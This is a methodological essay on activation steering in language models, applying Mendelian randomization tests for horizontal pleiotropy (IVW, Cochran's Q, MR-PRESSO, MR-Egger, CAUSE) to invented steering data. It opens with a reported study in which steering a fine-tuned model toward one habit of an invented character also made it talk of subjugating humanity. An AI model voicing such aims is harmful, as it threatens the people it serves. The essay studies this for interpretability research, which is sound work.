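# Horizontal pleiotropy in activation steering: when one edit shifts several behaviours, and what the sensitivity tests of Mendelian randomization would detect

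## Gene variants, steering vectors and the assumption they share

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. While the model produces text, an experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal state, which shifts the text toward a trait such as politeness or refusal. Other behaviours often shift too. Geneticists face a similar problem in Mendelian randomization, where they use a gene variant that shifts one trait, such as cholesterol, to find out whether that trait causes a disease. The method gives a false answer when the variant also affects the disease by a route that doesn't go through the trait. Geneticists call this horizontal pleiotropy and have built statistical tests to detect it. Nobody appears to have published results from applying those tests to steering data. The calculations below that do so are therefore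 new, and were not made by the researchers whose figures they use.

*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clean example of one vector changing two behaviours. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on documents about invented characters with two habits each. Quanquer is an alien devoted to quantum mechanics who intends to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Acaciawl likes owls and acacia trees. The documents alone changed the model's behaviour very little. The researchers then built a steering vector for one of each character's habits and steered the model with it. The intended habit rose to 100% of answers. The other habit, which the unsteered model never showed, reached 60% for Acaciawl, 70% for Ducky and 90% for Quanquer. These figures are peaks from a sweep over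 many settings, probably measured on only ten test questions, and most settings had much weaker effects. However, the same steering had no such effect on a copy of the model that had never seen the documents.

Steering the model toward quantum physics can thus also make it talk of subjugating humanity, and there are three possible explanations. Interest in quantum mechanics may cause the talk of conquest in this model. The vector may activate the whole Quanquer character, who has both habits, without either habit causing the other. Or the vector may contain some of the conquest direction by accident. Hahm and colleagues tested the third explanation by extracting a separate vector for the second habit and subtracting its share from the first vector. The second habit still appeared in up to 70% of answers for Acaciawl, 80% for Quanquer and 60% for Ducky. This makes simple overlap a poor explanation,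 but it does not help to choose between the other two.

### Making and adding a steering vector

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token, the activation, written h. The most widely used way to get a steering vector, according to *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), is a difference of means. The researcher collects texts that show the trait and texts that do not, records the activations at one layer for both piles, and subtracts one average from the other:

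v = (mean of h over texts with the trait) − (mean of h over texts without it)

During later use the experimenter adds the result back at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv

The coefficient α is the dose. A negative α steers the model away from the trait, and α = 0 leaves it unchanged. According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), Turner and colleagues built steering vectors from differences between opposing prompts in 2023, and Rimsky and colleagues averaged such differences over many examples in 2024 to get a steadier direction.

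Hahm and colleagues wrote five prompts that call for the habit and five that call for a contrasting one (e.g. eagles instead of owls) or a refusal. They sampled 500 answers for each side, used another language model to discard answers that did not fit their prompt, and averaged over the tokens of the remaining answers. Doses from different studies are hard to compare because the length of v matters as much as α. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) rescales v to length one, so α alone gives the size of the push.

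The subtraction puts every average difference between the two sets into v, whether or not it relates to the trait. If the answers about quantum mechanics also happen to be longer or more excited than the others, v includes length and excitement too, whatever the researcher calls it.

### A gene variant as a natural experiment

People with high LDL cholesterol have more heart disease, but they may also eat, smoke and exercise differently, and any of those differences could be the cause. Gene variants offer a way around this because people receive them at conception, before diet or illness can have an effect. Davies, Holmes and Davey Smith (2018), in *Reading Mendelian randomisation studies*, use the example of PCSK9, a gene that codes for an enzyme that breaks down LDL receptors on liver cells. Some variants alter the enzyme and therefore the amount of LDL in the blood, and people who carry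 them also have an altered risk of heart disease. This is evidence that LDL itself causes heart disease, and clinical trials of drugs against the enzyme later confirmed it. Davey Smith and Hemani (2014), in *Mendelian randomization*, compare this to a randomised trial in which inheritance assigns some people a higher average dose of a trait.

The variant here is the instrument, LDL is the exposure (the supposed cause) and heart disease is the outcome. An instrument has to meet three conditions:

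- Relevance: the instrument shifts the exposure.
- Independence: the instrument and the outcome share no common cause.
- Exclusion restriction: the instrument affects the outcome only through the exposure.

Data can confirm relevance. Independence is harder to confirm, but knowing how the instrument arose can justify assuming it, especially if the instrument was assigned at random. In *Valid Causal Inference with (Some) Invalid Instruments*, Hartford, Sridhar and colleagues (2020) call the exclusion restriction the most problematic of the three assumptions, because it can't be tested directly and other routes from the instrument to the outcome are hard to rule out. They give the example of judges, some of whom send more people to prison than others. Economists have used the random assignment of judges to estimate how prison affects people's later economic outcomes. But judges also hand out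 fines and warnings, which the data may not record, so the estimated effect of prison can be wrong even though the judges were assigned at random.

Steering experiments are in much the same position.

### Vertical and horizontal pleiotropy

Pleiotropy means that one variant influences several traits. It comes in a harmless and a harmful form. In genetics the two look like this:

- Vertical: *FTO* variant → body mass index → blood pressure
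- Horizontal: variant → drinking, and the same variant → smoking → blood pressure

In vertical pleiotropy, the variant affects the outcome only through the exposure, so the exclusion restriction holds. Variation in the gene *FTO* raises body mass index, and Davey Smith and Hemani note that it is also associated with blood pressure, coronary heart disease, insulin, glucose, bone density, kidney disease and diabetes. They say these associations should not count against the instrument, since a higher body mass index is expected to have such effects. In horizontal pleiotropy, a variant might affect both drinking and smoking, and a researcher studying drinking would wrongly attribute the effects of smoking to it.

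For a steering vector, with the Quanquer case as the example:

- Vertical: quantum vector → interest in quantum mechanics → talk of conquest
- Horizontal: quantum vector → interest in quantum mechanics, and the same vector → something else → talk of conquest

A long list of side effects therefore doesn't show how they arose. One variant's associations with two traits can't prove vertical pleiotropy either, as Hemani, Bowden and Davey Smith (2018) point out in *Evaluating the potential role of pleiotropy in Mendelian randomization studies*. Several variants help because, if all of them act only through the exposure, one that shifts the exposure twice as much as another should also shift the outcome twice as much. Departures from that pattern warn that some variants may affect the outcome in another way.

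The effects can also line up in proportion when the exposure has no effect on the outcome. This happens if all the instruments act on another trait that drives both the exposure and the outcome, which Hemani and colleagues call perfect confounding. It is a form of correlated pleiotropy, in which the instruments' effects that bypass the exposure are correlated with their effects on the exposure.

The Quanquer result may be a case of this. Hahm and colleagues also raised the interest in quantum mechanics in two other ways, prompting and fine-tuning (further training on example answers). Prompts that asked for the interest produced talk of conquest in 47% of answers. Fine-tuning on it also produced such talk, whereas fine-tuning on an interest in chemistry did so in only 10% of answers. All three interventions could be acting through the character, so their matching results are weaker evidence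 than they would normally be that the interest is the cause.

### Side effects and causes are separate questions

Experimenters can check whether a vector has side effects by running the model with and without it and comparing scores on other behaviours. A later section describes a study that does this for 67 behaviours. The genetic tests add nothing to this comparison, because it detects a side effect whichever route produced it. Anyone who deploys the quantum vector, for example, gets the talk of conquest either way.

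Saying that trait X causes behaviour Y is a stronger claim than saying that a vector for X changes Y. If X causes Y, other ways of raising X will also raise Y, and refining the vector won't remove the effect on Y as long as the vector still raises X. If the effect is horizontal, meaning that it bypasses X, a better vector might raise X without changing Y. Inferring from the vector's effects that X causes Y requires the exclusion restriction, and the genetic tests are useful only for this inference.

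The two claims are easy to confuse because researchers use the same experiment to support both. A researcher adds a vector labelled X, sees Y rise, and writes that X increases Y. The measurement supports the claim that adding the vector increases Y, but concluding that X increases Y also requires an argument that the vector affects Y only through X.

### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

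The independence assumption is easier to justify in steering than in genetics. Burgess, Davey Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for performing Mendelian randomization investigations*, note that inheritance is truly random only given the parents' genes. Across a whole population, variants can correlate with latitude or social position, people tend to have children with people like themselves, and parents' genes can affect a child through the home they create. A steering experiment avoids these problems because the experimenter decides when to add the vector. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the model always picks its most probable next token, so two runs on the same prompt can differ only because of α, whereas geneticists cannot observe the same person with the other variant.

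Random assignment secures independence but not the exclusion restriction. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) describe experiments in which a steered model writes texts and human readers, randomly assigned to them, rate qualities such as civility. The researchers write that steering is "rarely 'surgical'" and tends to change correlated features of the text as well, so they adjust for the rest of the text statistically.

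Relevance can be measured directly, and it can fail. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a direction associated with a particular action was added to the last stretch of a model's reasoning. The model switched to the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same size. Such a vector is useless as an instrument, whatever else it changes. Random vectors make good controls because, in activations as large as the 2,048 numbers used in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction under study.

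Relevance can be real but weak, and Davies and colleagues warn that weak instruments magnify the bias from any horizontal pleiotropy. In an invented example, X has no effect on Y, but a vector directly raises Y by 0.01. The apparent effect of X on Y is the change in Y divided by the change in X. If the vector raises X by 0.5, the apparent effect is 0.02. If it raises X by only 0.02, the apparent effect is 0.5.

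Steering also gives researchers more control over dose than geneticists have. A person carries zero, one or two copies of a variant for life, but researchers can set α to any value, including negative ones, and change it between runs. Strong doses can put the model in a state it would never reach without steering. For this reason, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) includes a test with an edit the same size as a change that occurs naturally between two prompts. Feldman and colleagues add that when a larger dose no longer raises the target proportionally, it has probably begun to raise related concepts.

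Experimenters can also block routes inside the model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered models toward refusal while freezing their attention scores, the weights that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. Steering lost only 8.83% of its performance across three model families, so most of the effect must take another route. The closest equivalent in genetics is a test in people without the exposure, such as children who have never smoked. If a gene variant associated with smoking is still associated with the outcome in this group, smoking cannot be the route.

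The analogy breaks down because genetic variants and steering vectors have different origins. People inherit variants that nobody designed, and variants in different genes often act through different biology. Davey Smith and Hemani cite nine variants in six genes that all lower LDL and all give a similar estimate of its effect on heart disease. Unrelated errors would be unlikely to agree so well. Researchers build steering vectors, often all in the same way. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model takes a definition of the trait, writes contrasting prompts, and applies each pair to a set of questions. A quirk of that model's writing could end up in every vector. Changing the steering method may not help much, because Cheng and colleagues found that different methods applied at the same layer work through interchangeable circuits. Ten vectors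 from one pipeline may amount to little more than one instrument, so their agreement should count for less.

### The control-handle argument

Suppose a vector for X passes every check so far and moves the text toward X each time. Does the model then have a variable for X? Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that this does not follow. A steering experiment establishes that

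p(y | do(h := h + αv)) varies with α

where y is the model's output and "do" marks a change that the experimenter imposes. This makes v a control handle. The stronger claim is that v matches an internal variable through which the model itself computes y. The vector might mix several concepts, though, or be one of many that work equally well, or exploit a shortcut that the model's ordinary processing never takes. Joshi and colleagues would want to see the vector work on new kinds of text, act within a narrow part of the activation space, and combine with the model's other computations as the supposed variable should.

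In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) found that a set of steering vectors contained information about verb bias, a verb's preference for one sentence structure over another. Editing this information changed the structures that the model produced. The same vectors also contained error signals that the model did not use when it produced text. Decoding a concept from a steering vector therefore does not prove that the concept causes the vector's effect.

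Joshi and colleagues attribute a pragmatic reply to Nanda and colleagues, who would judge interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen tasks and set the deeper question aside. That seems right for someone who only wants politer output, at least until the steering vector fails on unfamiliar prompts. But it doesn't help establish that X causes Y, because that claim presupposes an X for the effect to pass through.

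Geneticists have had the same problem with labels. Davey Smith and Hemani describe a variant that raises the blood level of an antioxidant enzyme, EC-SOD, and is associated with substantially more heart disease. If the variant is treated simply as raising the enzyme, this suggests that antioxidants are bad for the heart. More likely, the variant lowers the enzyme in the artery walls, where it would do some good, and leaves more of it in the blood, where researchers measure it. The relevance assumption then held for the level in the blood, but the level in the artery walls was probably the one that mattered. An experimenter who scores a trait from a model's output takes a similar risk, since the output may not reflect what changed inside the model.

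In *Exploring pleiotropy in Mendelian randomisation analyses*, Reed, Wootton and colleagues (2024) found that variants geneticists use as instruments for taking up smoking were also associated with less risk avoidance in children, nearly all of them too young to have smoked. Parents' smoking might account for a little of that, but Reed and colleagues think it more likely that the variants affect other traits directly, or that smoking was never their primary trait, in which case they are mislabelled. The quantum vector could likewise be a mislabelled vector for the character Quanquer. Quanquer is also an alien, so an easy test is to see whether the vector makes the model claim to be one.

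## The tests worked by hand on six steering vectors

The genetic tests need several instruments and three numbers for each: its effect on the exposure, its effect on the outcome, and the standard error of the effect on the outcome, which measures how much chance could have shifted that estimate. The easiest way to learn what the tests do is to run them on data with a known answer, so this section uses invented data. The calculations are also new, and only the formulas come from geneticists.

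Suppose that six steering vectors raise trait X by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 points. Each vector's effect on behaviour Y has a standard error of 0.05. To keep the arithmetic clean, the effects contain no actual noise, but the standard error still enters the formulas because a researcher would not know that chance had been so kind. For each vector,

Γ = θγ + α

where γ is its effect on X, Γ its effect on Y, θ the causal effect of X on Y, and α the pleiotropic part, which bypasses X. The exclusion restriction holds for a vector if its α is zero. The researcher sees γ and Γ and wants θ. Four different stories about α produce these effects on Y:

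| Vector | Effect on X | Effect on Y, cases A and D | Effect on Y, case B | Effect on Y, case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

### Case A: every vector is valid

In case A, θ is 0.5 and every α is zero, so each vector's ratio estimate, Γ/γ, is 0.5. The standard way to combine ratio estimates is the inverse-variance-weighted (IVW) estimate, an average that gives more weight to more precise ratios:

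θ(IVW) = Σ(γΓ/σ²) / Σ(γ²/σ²)

Here σ, the standard error of Γ, is the same for all six vectors, so it cancels and the estimate is 1.82/3.64 = 0.50, with a standard error of 0.026. Strong vectors dominate the estimate because they get more weight. Vector 6 has 36 times the weight of vector 1.

The IVW estimate assumes that every instrument is valid, or at least that the pleiotropic effects cancel out. Bowden, Davey Smith and Burgess (2015), in *Mendelian randomization with invalid instruments*, give the error that results otherwise. With equal standard errors it is

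bias = Σ(γα) / Σγ²

A single invalid vector is enough to make this nonzero, and collecting more data does not shrink it.

Cochran's Q tests whether the ratio estimates disagree by more than chance would explain:

Q = Σ(γ²/σ²)(Γ/γ − θ(IVW))²

If all the instruments are valid and X has the same effect on Y whichever vector moves it, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are instruments. For six vectors, Q should average 5 and exceed 11.1 one time in twenty. In case A it is zero, and real data would almost never agree that well. Burgess and Thompson (2017), in *Interpreting findings from Mendelian randomization using the MR-Egger method*, note that unusually close agreement can be luck or can mean that the researcher picked instruments that resemble one another. Steering vectors from one pipeline may be similar in this way.

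### Case B: one vector has a second route to Y

In case B, vector 3 adds 0.4 to Y by a route that bypasses X. The IVW estimate rises to 0.57, a modest error because vector 3 carries only about a tenth of the weight. But Q rises to 57.7 on 5 degrees of freedom, and vector 3 contributes 52.0 of that. A Q that large would occur by chance less than once in a billion tries.

A leave-one-out analysis, which recalculates the IVW estimate after dropping each vector in turn, shows the same thing more plainly. Dropping vector 3 gives an estimate of 0.50, while dropping any other vector gives one between 0.57 and 0.61.

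MR-PRESSO turns this into a formal test. Verbanck, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of widespread horizontal pleiotropy in causal relationships inferred from Mendelian randomization*, built it in three parts:

- The global test leaves out one instrument at a time, uses the rest to predict the missing instrument's effect on the outcome, and squares the error. It adds up the squared errors and compares the sum with sums from simulated data without pleiotropy.
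- The outlier test makes the same comparison for each instrument separately, with a correction for the number of instruments, and removes those that fail.
- The distortion test asks whether the removal changed the IVW estimate by more than removing random instruments would.

Based on the other five vectors, vector 3 should raise Y by 0.30, but it raises Y by 0.70, a squared error of 0.16. The squared errors for all six vectors sum to 0.19. Without pleiotropy the sum would average 0.015 and rarely exceed 0.03, so the global test clearly detects pleiotropy. The outlier test removes vector 3, and the estimate returns to 0.50. Vector 6 is valid, but vector 3 distorts the prediction for it so much that the test nearly removes it too, with a corrected p-value of 0.053. According to Verbanck and colleagues, the method needs at least half of the instruments to be valid.

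Other methods keep every instrument but limit the damage that a bad one can do. Bowden, Davey Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Consistent Estimation in Mendelian Randomization with Some Invalid Instruments*, proposed the weighted median. The researcher sorts the ratio estimates from smallest to largest, gives each its share of the IVW weight, and places it at the percentile

100 × (sum of the weights up to and including this one − half of its own weight)

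The estimate is the value at the 50th percentile, which usually lies between two ratios. It approaches the true effect as the data grow if valid instruments have more than half of the weight. In case B, they have about 90% of it, and the weighted median is 0.50.

*Robust inference in summary data Mendelian randomization* (Hartwig, Davey Smith and Bowden, 2017) describes the mode-based estimate, which is the most common ratio. Ratios in real data are never exactly equal, so the method draws a small bell curve around each, adds the curves together and takes the ratio at the highest point. It also gives 0.50 in case B. It can work even when most instruments are invalid, as long as the valid ones form the largest group with similar ratios. In one of the paper's illustrations, two valid variants out of eight are enough, because the six invalid ones all have different errors. In another, three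 of the invalid variants share an error and outnumber the two valid ones, so the estimate falls at their ratio and is wrong.

### Case C: every vector adds the same amount to Y

Now suppose every vector adds 0.2 to Y on top of its effect through X. This might happen if adding any vector disturbed the model enough to change Y. A control vector would reveal this effect directly.

The IVW estimate is now 0.73, nearly 50% above the true 0.5. Q is 18.5, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tries, so a researcher would know that something was wrong. But the methods that worked in case B do not correct the estimate. The weighted median is about 0.70, and so is a weighted mode-based estimate with Hartwig and colleagues' default settings. Leave-one-out estimates run from 0.72 to 0.77. MR-PRESSO removes vector 1, whose pleiotropic effect is no larger than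 the other vectors' but is the largest relative to its small effect on X. The corrected estimate is still 0.72.

All these methods look for a valid majority, or at least a valid group, and here there is none. MR-Egger regression, from Bowden, Davey Smith and Burgess's 2015 paper, does not need one. It fits a straight line to the effects on Y against the effects on X, again weighting by 1/σ², and does not force the line through zero:

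Γ = intercept + slope × γ

The slope estimates θ, and the intercept estimates the average pleiotropic effect. In case C the line fits exactly, with a slope of 0.50 and an intercept of 0.20. MR-Egger recovers the correct θ even though every instrument is invalid.

It relies on the InSIDE assumption ("instrument strength independent of direct effect"), which requires the pleiotropic effects to be uncorrelated with the effects on X. Case C meets this assumption because α is the same for every vector. Burgess and Thompson describe the method as a test for a dose–response relationship. If X causes Y, vectors that raise X more should raise Y more, even if every vector also adds the same constant to Y.

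The standard error of the intercept is

σ × s × √(1/J + γ̄²/Σ(γ − γ̄)²)

where J is the number of instruments, γ̄ their average effect on X, and s a measure of how far the points scatter around the line compared with what σ predicts. Burgess and Thompson do not let s fall below 1, since nothing in biology would make valid instruments agree better than chance allows. With s = 1 the standard error in case C is 0.047, so the intercept is more than four standard errors from zero. On the data from case B, by contrast, the one bad vector makes the points scatter widely, and s rises to 3.6. The intercept is 0.11 with a standard error of about 0.17, so MR-Egger would miss the very problem that Q and MR-PRESSO catch most easily.

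With these six vectors, even a constant pleiotropic effect would have to be fairly large, about 0.13, for the intercept test to detect it four times out of five.

MR-Egger also needs vectors of different strengths. If an experimenter adjusted the doses in case C so that each vector raised X by 0.7 points, each would raise Y by 0.55. The ratio estimates would all be 0.79, so Q would be zero and would not reveal the pleiotropy. MR-Egger would not reveal it either, because every point would lie in the same place and it could not fit a line.

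### Case D: a hidden trait moves in step with X

In case D, X has a small effect on Y (θ = 0.1). Each vector also raises a hidden trait U by exactly as much as it raises X, and each point of U adds 0.4 to Y. A vector's total effect on Y is therefore 0.1γ + 0.4γ = 0.5γ, the same as in case A.

Every result is also the same. The IVW estimate, the weighted median, the mode-based estimate and the MR-Egger slope are all 0.50. Q and the MR-Egger intercept are both zero, and MR-PRESSO finds no outliers. All the tests pass, but the estimate is five times the true effect. This is perfect confounding. It may also explain the Quanquer result, with X as interest in quantum mechanics, Y as talk of conquest, and U as the character as a whole.

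No test on the same numbers can determine θ without a further assumption, because six vectors give six equations of the form Γ = θγ + α with seven unknowns, θ and the six values of α. Measuring X and Y in every individual, and not just the average effects, doesn't solve this. *Bayesian Mendelian Randomization* (Berzuini, Guo and colleagues, 2016) counts 2J + 6 unknowns in its model of such data and only 2J + 5 conditions to determine them, which is 18 unknowns and 17 conditions for six instruments. The further assumption could be InSIDE or the belief that some instruments are valid.

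It can also come from a different kind of instrument. Suppose the experimenter builds a seventh vector from, for example, physics lectures instead of the character's answers. It raises X by 0.6 and doesn't change U, so it raises Y by only 0.06. Its ratio estimate is 0.1, which is the true value. The IVW estimate changes only slightly, to 0.46, but Q rises to 21.0 on 6 degrees of freedom, which would happen by chance about twice in a thousand tries.

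MR-PRESSO uses the other six vectors to predict that the seventh will raise Y by 0.30. The observed rise is only 0.06, so MR-PRESSO removes the seventh vector as an outlier, which brings the estimate back to 0.50. The weighted median and the mode-based estimate are also 0.50, and MR-Egger gives a slope of 0.53 with no significant intercept. These methods are meant to correct for bad instruments, but here they all give estimates at or near the one from the six misleading vectors, although the seventh is the only good one.

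| | A | B | C | D | D with seventh vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of X on Y | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| IVW estimate | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Q (degrees of freedom) | 0 (5) | 57.7 (5) | 18.5 (5) | 0 (5) | 21.0 (6) |
| Weighted median | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Estimate after MR-PRESSO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MR-Egger slope | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
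| MR-Egger intercept (standard error) | 0 (0.05) | 0.11 (0.17) | 0.20 (0.05) | 0 (0.05) | −0.05 (0.09) |

An outlier is therefore a reason to find out how a vector differs from the others before deciding whether to delete it. Burgess and colleagues say in their guidelines that these methods work better against problems that affect a few variants than against problems that affect all of them systematically. Vectors from a single pipeline are much more likely to have systematic problems.

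If the experimenter suspects U and can measure it, there is a direct solution. Multivariable Mendelian randomization regresses the effects on Y on the effects on both traits at once, with no intercept:

Γ = θ(X) × effect on X + θ(U) × effect on U

With all seven vectors, this recovers the true values, 0.1 for X and 0.4 for U. With the original six it cannot, because X and U always rise together (they are collinear). An effect of 0.5 for X and none for U fits perfectly, and so does any other pair that adds up to 0.5. *Outlier Detection in Mendelian Randomization*, which covers outliers in this multivariable setting, lists the absence of such collinearity among the method's requirements. *An examination of multivariable Mendelian randomization* explains that the instruments must still predict X after the researcher has used them to predict U, so predicting each trait strongly is not enough.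 In *Testing and correcting for weak and pleiotropic instruments*, Sanderson, Spiller and Bowden (2021) developed a conditional F-statistic, which measures how strongly the instruments predict one trait given the others.

In the invented data, only the seventh vector separates X from U. The estimate for X is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.083, so a researcher could not distinguish it from zero. Three vectors like the seventh would bring the standard error below 0.05, but dozens more like the original six would not help. Even with three, the regression accounts only for measured traits. As *Multivariable Mendelian Randomization With Weak Instruments* (2026) explains, a valid instrument still must not affect the outcome through a confounder or any route outside the listed exposures.

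### How often the tests go wrong in simulations

The worked examples leave out noise. Geneticists have measured how the tests perform on noisy data by simulating thousands of data sets in which they know which variants are invalid.

The MR-Egger intercept test detects pleiotropy much more often when there are many instruments. In the 2015 paper, Bowden and colleagues simulated an exposure with no effect on the outcome and instruments that all had positive pleiotropic effects, independent of their strength. With 3 instruments, the test detected the pleiotropy in 6% of data sets, barely more than the 5% of false alarms expected with no pleiotropy. The detection rate rose to 17% with 10 instruments, 67% with 50 and 94% with 150. A steering study with six or ten vectors would therefore usually pass the test even if its vectors were invalid.

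In the same simulation, adding instruments raised the IVW estimate's rate of false positives (cases in which it found a causal effect that did not exist) from 13% with 3 instruments to 58% with 10 and 100% with 50. The bias hardly changed, but the standard error shrank, so the wrong estimate was statistically significant more often.

The share of invalid instruments matters more for the median and the mode. Hartwig and colleagues simulated 30 instruments with positive pleiotropy that satisfied InSIDE. The weighted median's false-positive rate was 4% when a tenth of the instruments were invalid, 27% at three tenths and 80% at half. The simple mode-based estimate's rate stayed at or below about 3% until two fifths were invalid, then reached 13% at half and 63% at three fifths. However, the mode-based estimate has less power to detect real effects than the IVW estimate or the weighted median.

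MR-Egger has less power to detect a real effect. The 2016 simulations by Bowden and colleagues used 25 instruments, a tenth of them invalid in random directions, and a real causal effect of 0.1. The weighted median detected the effect in 24% of the larger data sets, the IVW estimate in 22% and MR-Egger in 7%. A null result from MR-Egger is therefore very weak evidence that X has no effect.

The same simulations included a scenario close to case D, in which the invalid variants all acted through one confounder. The exposure had no effect on the outcome, but when 30% of the variants were invalid, IVW falsely detected one in 94% of the larger data sets, MR-Egger in 87% and the weighted median in 84%. A version of the median that gives less weight to outliers did so in 68%. MR-Egger's average estimate was the furthest from zero, at 0.70 against 0.43 for IVW and the weighted median. Burgess and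 Thompson attribute this to a failure of InSIDE. The more a variant moves the confounder, the more it moves both the exposure and the outcome, so pleiotropy and strength rise together.

Slob and Burgess (2020), in *A comparison of robust Mendelian randomization methods using summary data*, put nine methods through the same simulations. One of them is the contamination mixture method, which assumes that valid ratio estimates cluster around the true effect while invalid ones scatter widely around zero, and searches for the effect that best fits such a mixture. These are the percentages of false positives for five of the methods when the invalid variants affected the outcome both directly and through a confounder:

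| Method | 10 instruments: 30% invalid | 50% | 70% | 100 instruments: 30% invalid | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted median | 17.9 | 38.4 | 59.9 | 25.8 | 61.9 | 88.1 |
| Mode-based estimate | 13.2 | 31.7 | 62.1 | 4.2 | 12.0 | 46.5 |
| MR-PRESSO | 15.5 | 22.3 | 30.1 | 65.8 | 94.3 | 99.3 |
| MR-Egger | 9.8 | 9.7 | 9.6 | 16.2 | 15.9 | 11.4 |
| Contamination mixture | 6.0 | 8.0 | 16.3 | 6.9 | 10.7 | 19.9 |

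MR-PRESSO performs much worse as the number of instruments grows, because small biases remain after outliers are removed while the standard error shrinks. The IVW estimate on which it is based has the same problem. MR-Egger appears to perform well here mainly because its estimates are so imprecise that they seldom reach significance.

The contamination mixture method did well in Slob and Burgess's simulations, but that result would not carry over to case D. Each invalid variant in the simulations had its own randomly drawn error, so the invalid ratios disagreed with one another and the valid ones stood out. In case D the invalid vectors' ratios agree perfectly. Experiments would have to show whether the ratios from invalid steering vectors scatter or agree, which probably depends on how differently the researchers built the vectors.

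The choice of threshold also matters for methods that remove outliers. Slob and Burgess applied six methods to 94 real variants for body mass index and found that they ranked the outliers in the same order, but the number of variants they classed as outliers ranged from 2 to 45. Slob and Burgess suggest picking one method and varying its threshold.

Detecting pleiotropy is easier than correcting for it. In simulations with 50 variants, Verbanck and colleagues found that the MR-PRESSO global test had acceptable power once 5 of the variants were pleiotropic. The ordinary Q test gave false positives in 5% to 25% of data sets without any pleiotropy, so they preferred a modified version that kept the false-positive rate near 5%.

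### Methods for correlated pleiotropy

Several newer methods try to handle case D directly. The best known is CAUSE (2020), which uses variants from across the whole genome, including many with weak effects, and compares two models of how they act. In both models, some unknown share of the variants acts through a hidden factor that affects the exposure and the outcome, and any variant may also have a separate pleiotropic effect. Only one model includes a causal effect of the exposure. CAUSE reports evidence for a causal effect if that model predicts the data clearly better.

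A real causal effect should show up in every variant that moves the exposure, whereas a hidden factor should show up in only some. CAUSE therefore has to assume that only a minority of variants act through the hidden factor, and its default settings strongly favour a small share. If all of them act through it, as they do through U in case D, the pattern is identical to causation, and CAUSE would report a causal effect.

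*Cross-ancestry genetic investigation of schizophrenia, cannabis use disorder, and tobacco smoking* applied CAUSE to people of European ancestry and found evidence that each of the three traits causes the other two. MR-PRESSO gave the same result after outliers were removed, but MR-Egger detected only an effect of smoking on cannabis use disorder. All six effects may be real, but the results could look much the same if most of the variants acted through a general liability.

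Bayesian methods express their assumption as a prior, which describes what the researcher believes before seeing the data. Berzuini and colleagues use a "horseshoe" prior, which pulls small pleiotropic effects almost to zero and leaves large ones nearly unchanged, so that clearly pleiotropic instruments lose their influence. Their method still requires InSIDE. A later method, MR-Horse, allows pleiotropic effects to correlate with effects on the exposure, but both methods need some instruments to have little or no pleiotropy.

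All of these methods still require an assumption about how many instruments share the hidden route. That assumption is harder to defend for six vectors from a single pipeline than for variants in many different genes. CAUSE is also impractical here because it needs a very large number of variants to estimate what typical pleiotropy looks like. A few vectors deliberately built in different ways would probably be more useful than any of these models.

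### Traps in applying the tests to steering

**Weak vectors.** The formulas treat the effects on X as exact, but a real experiment estimates them from a limited number of answers. Errors in γ usually bias the estimate toward zero if X and Y are measured on separate samples. Geneticists measure the strength of instruments with an F-statistic and often want it to exceed 10, though *MendelianRandomization v0.9.0*, which describes a software package for these analyses, treats that figure as a rough guide. It adds that with several exposures the bias is not necessarily toward zero.

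Noise in the estimated effects on X shrinks the MR-Egger slope more than the IVW estimate, because the slope depends on differences between the instruments' strengths, which noise obscures. Bowden, Del Greco and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the suitability of summary data for two-sample Mendelian randomization analyses*, therefore use I² to judge whether a set of instruments suits MR-Egger. I² runs from 0 to 1, and the estimated slope is roughly the true slope multiplied by I². Suppose that the effects on X in case A had a standard error of 0.2. The average F would be about 16, which seems safe, and the IVW estimate would fall only from 0.50 to about 0.47. But the MR-Egger slope would fall to about 0.39, and an intercept of about 0.08 would appear even though every vector was valid.

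A similar problem arises if researchers try many layers and doses and keep the vectors that moved X most. Some of those vectors will have ranked high partly by chance, so their measured effects will be too large. Geneticists call this the winner's curse. Measuring the chosen vectors again on new prompts removes it.

**Signs.** A geneticist can describe a variant by either of its two versions. If one version raises both X and Y by 0.4, the other lowers both by 0.4. This choice changes the MR-Egger estimate but not the IVW estimate. Lin, Pan and Pan (2022), in *A practical problem with Egger regression in Mendelian randomization*, found that for fasting glucose and stroke the MR-Egger slope was −0.44 with one coding and 0.17 with another, both statistically significant. Researchers usually code every instrument so that it raises the exposure. Lin and colleagues point out that this makes the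 result reproducible but doesn't guarantee that InSIDE holds for that coding rather than another.

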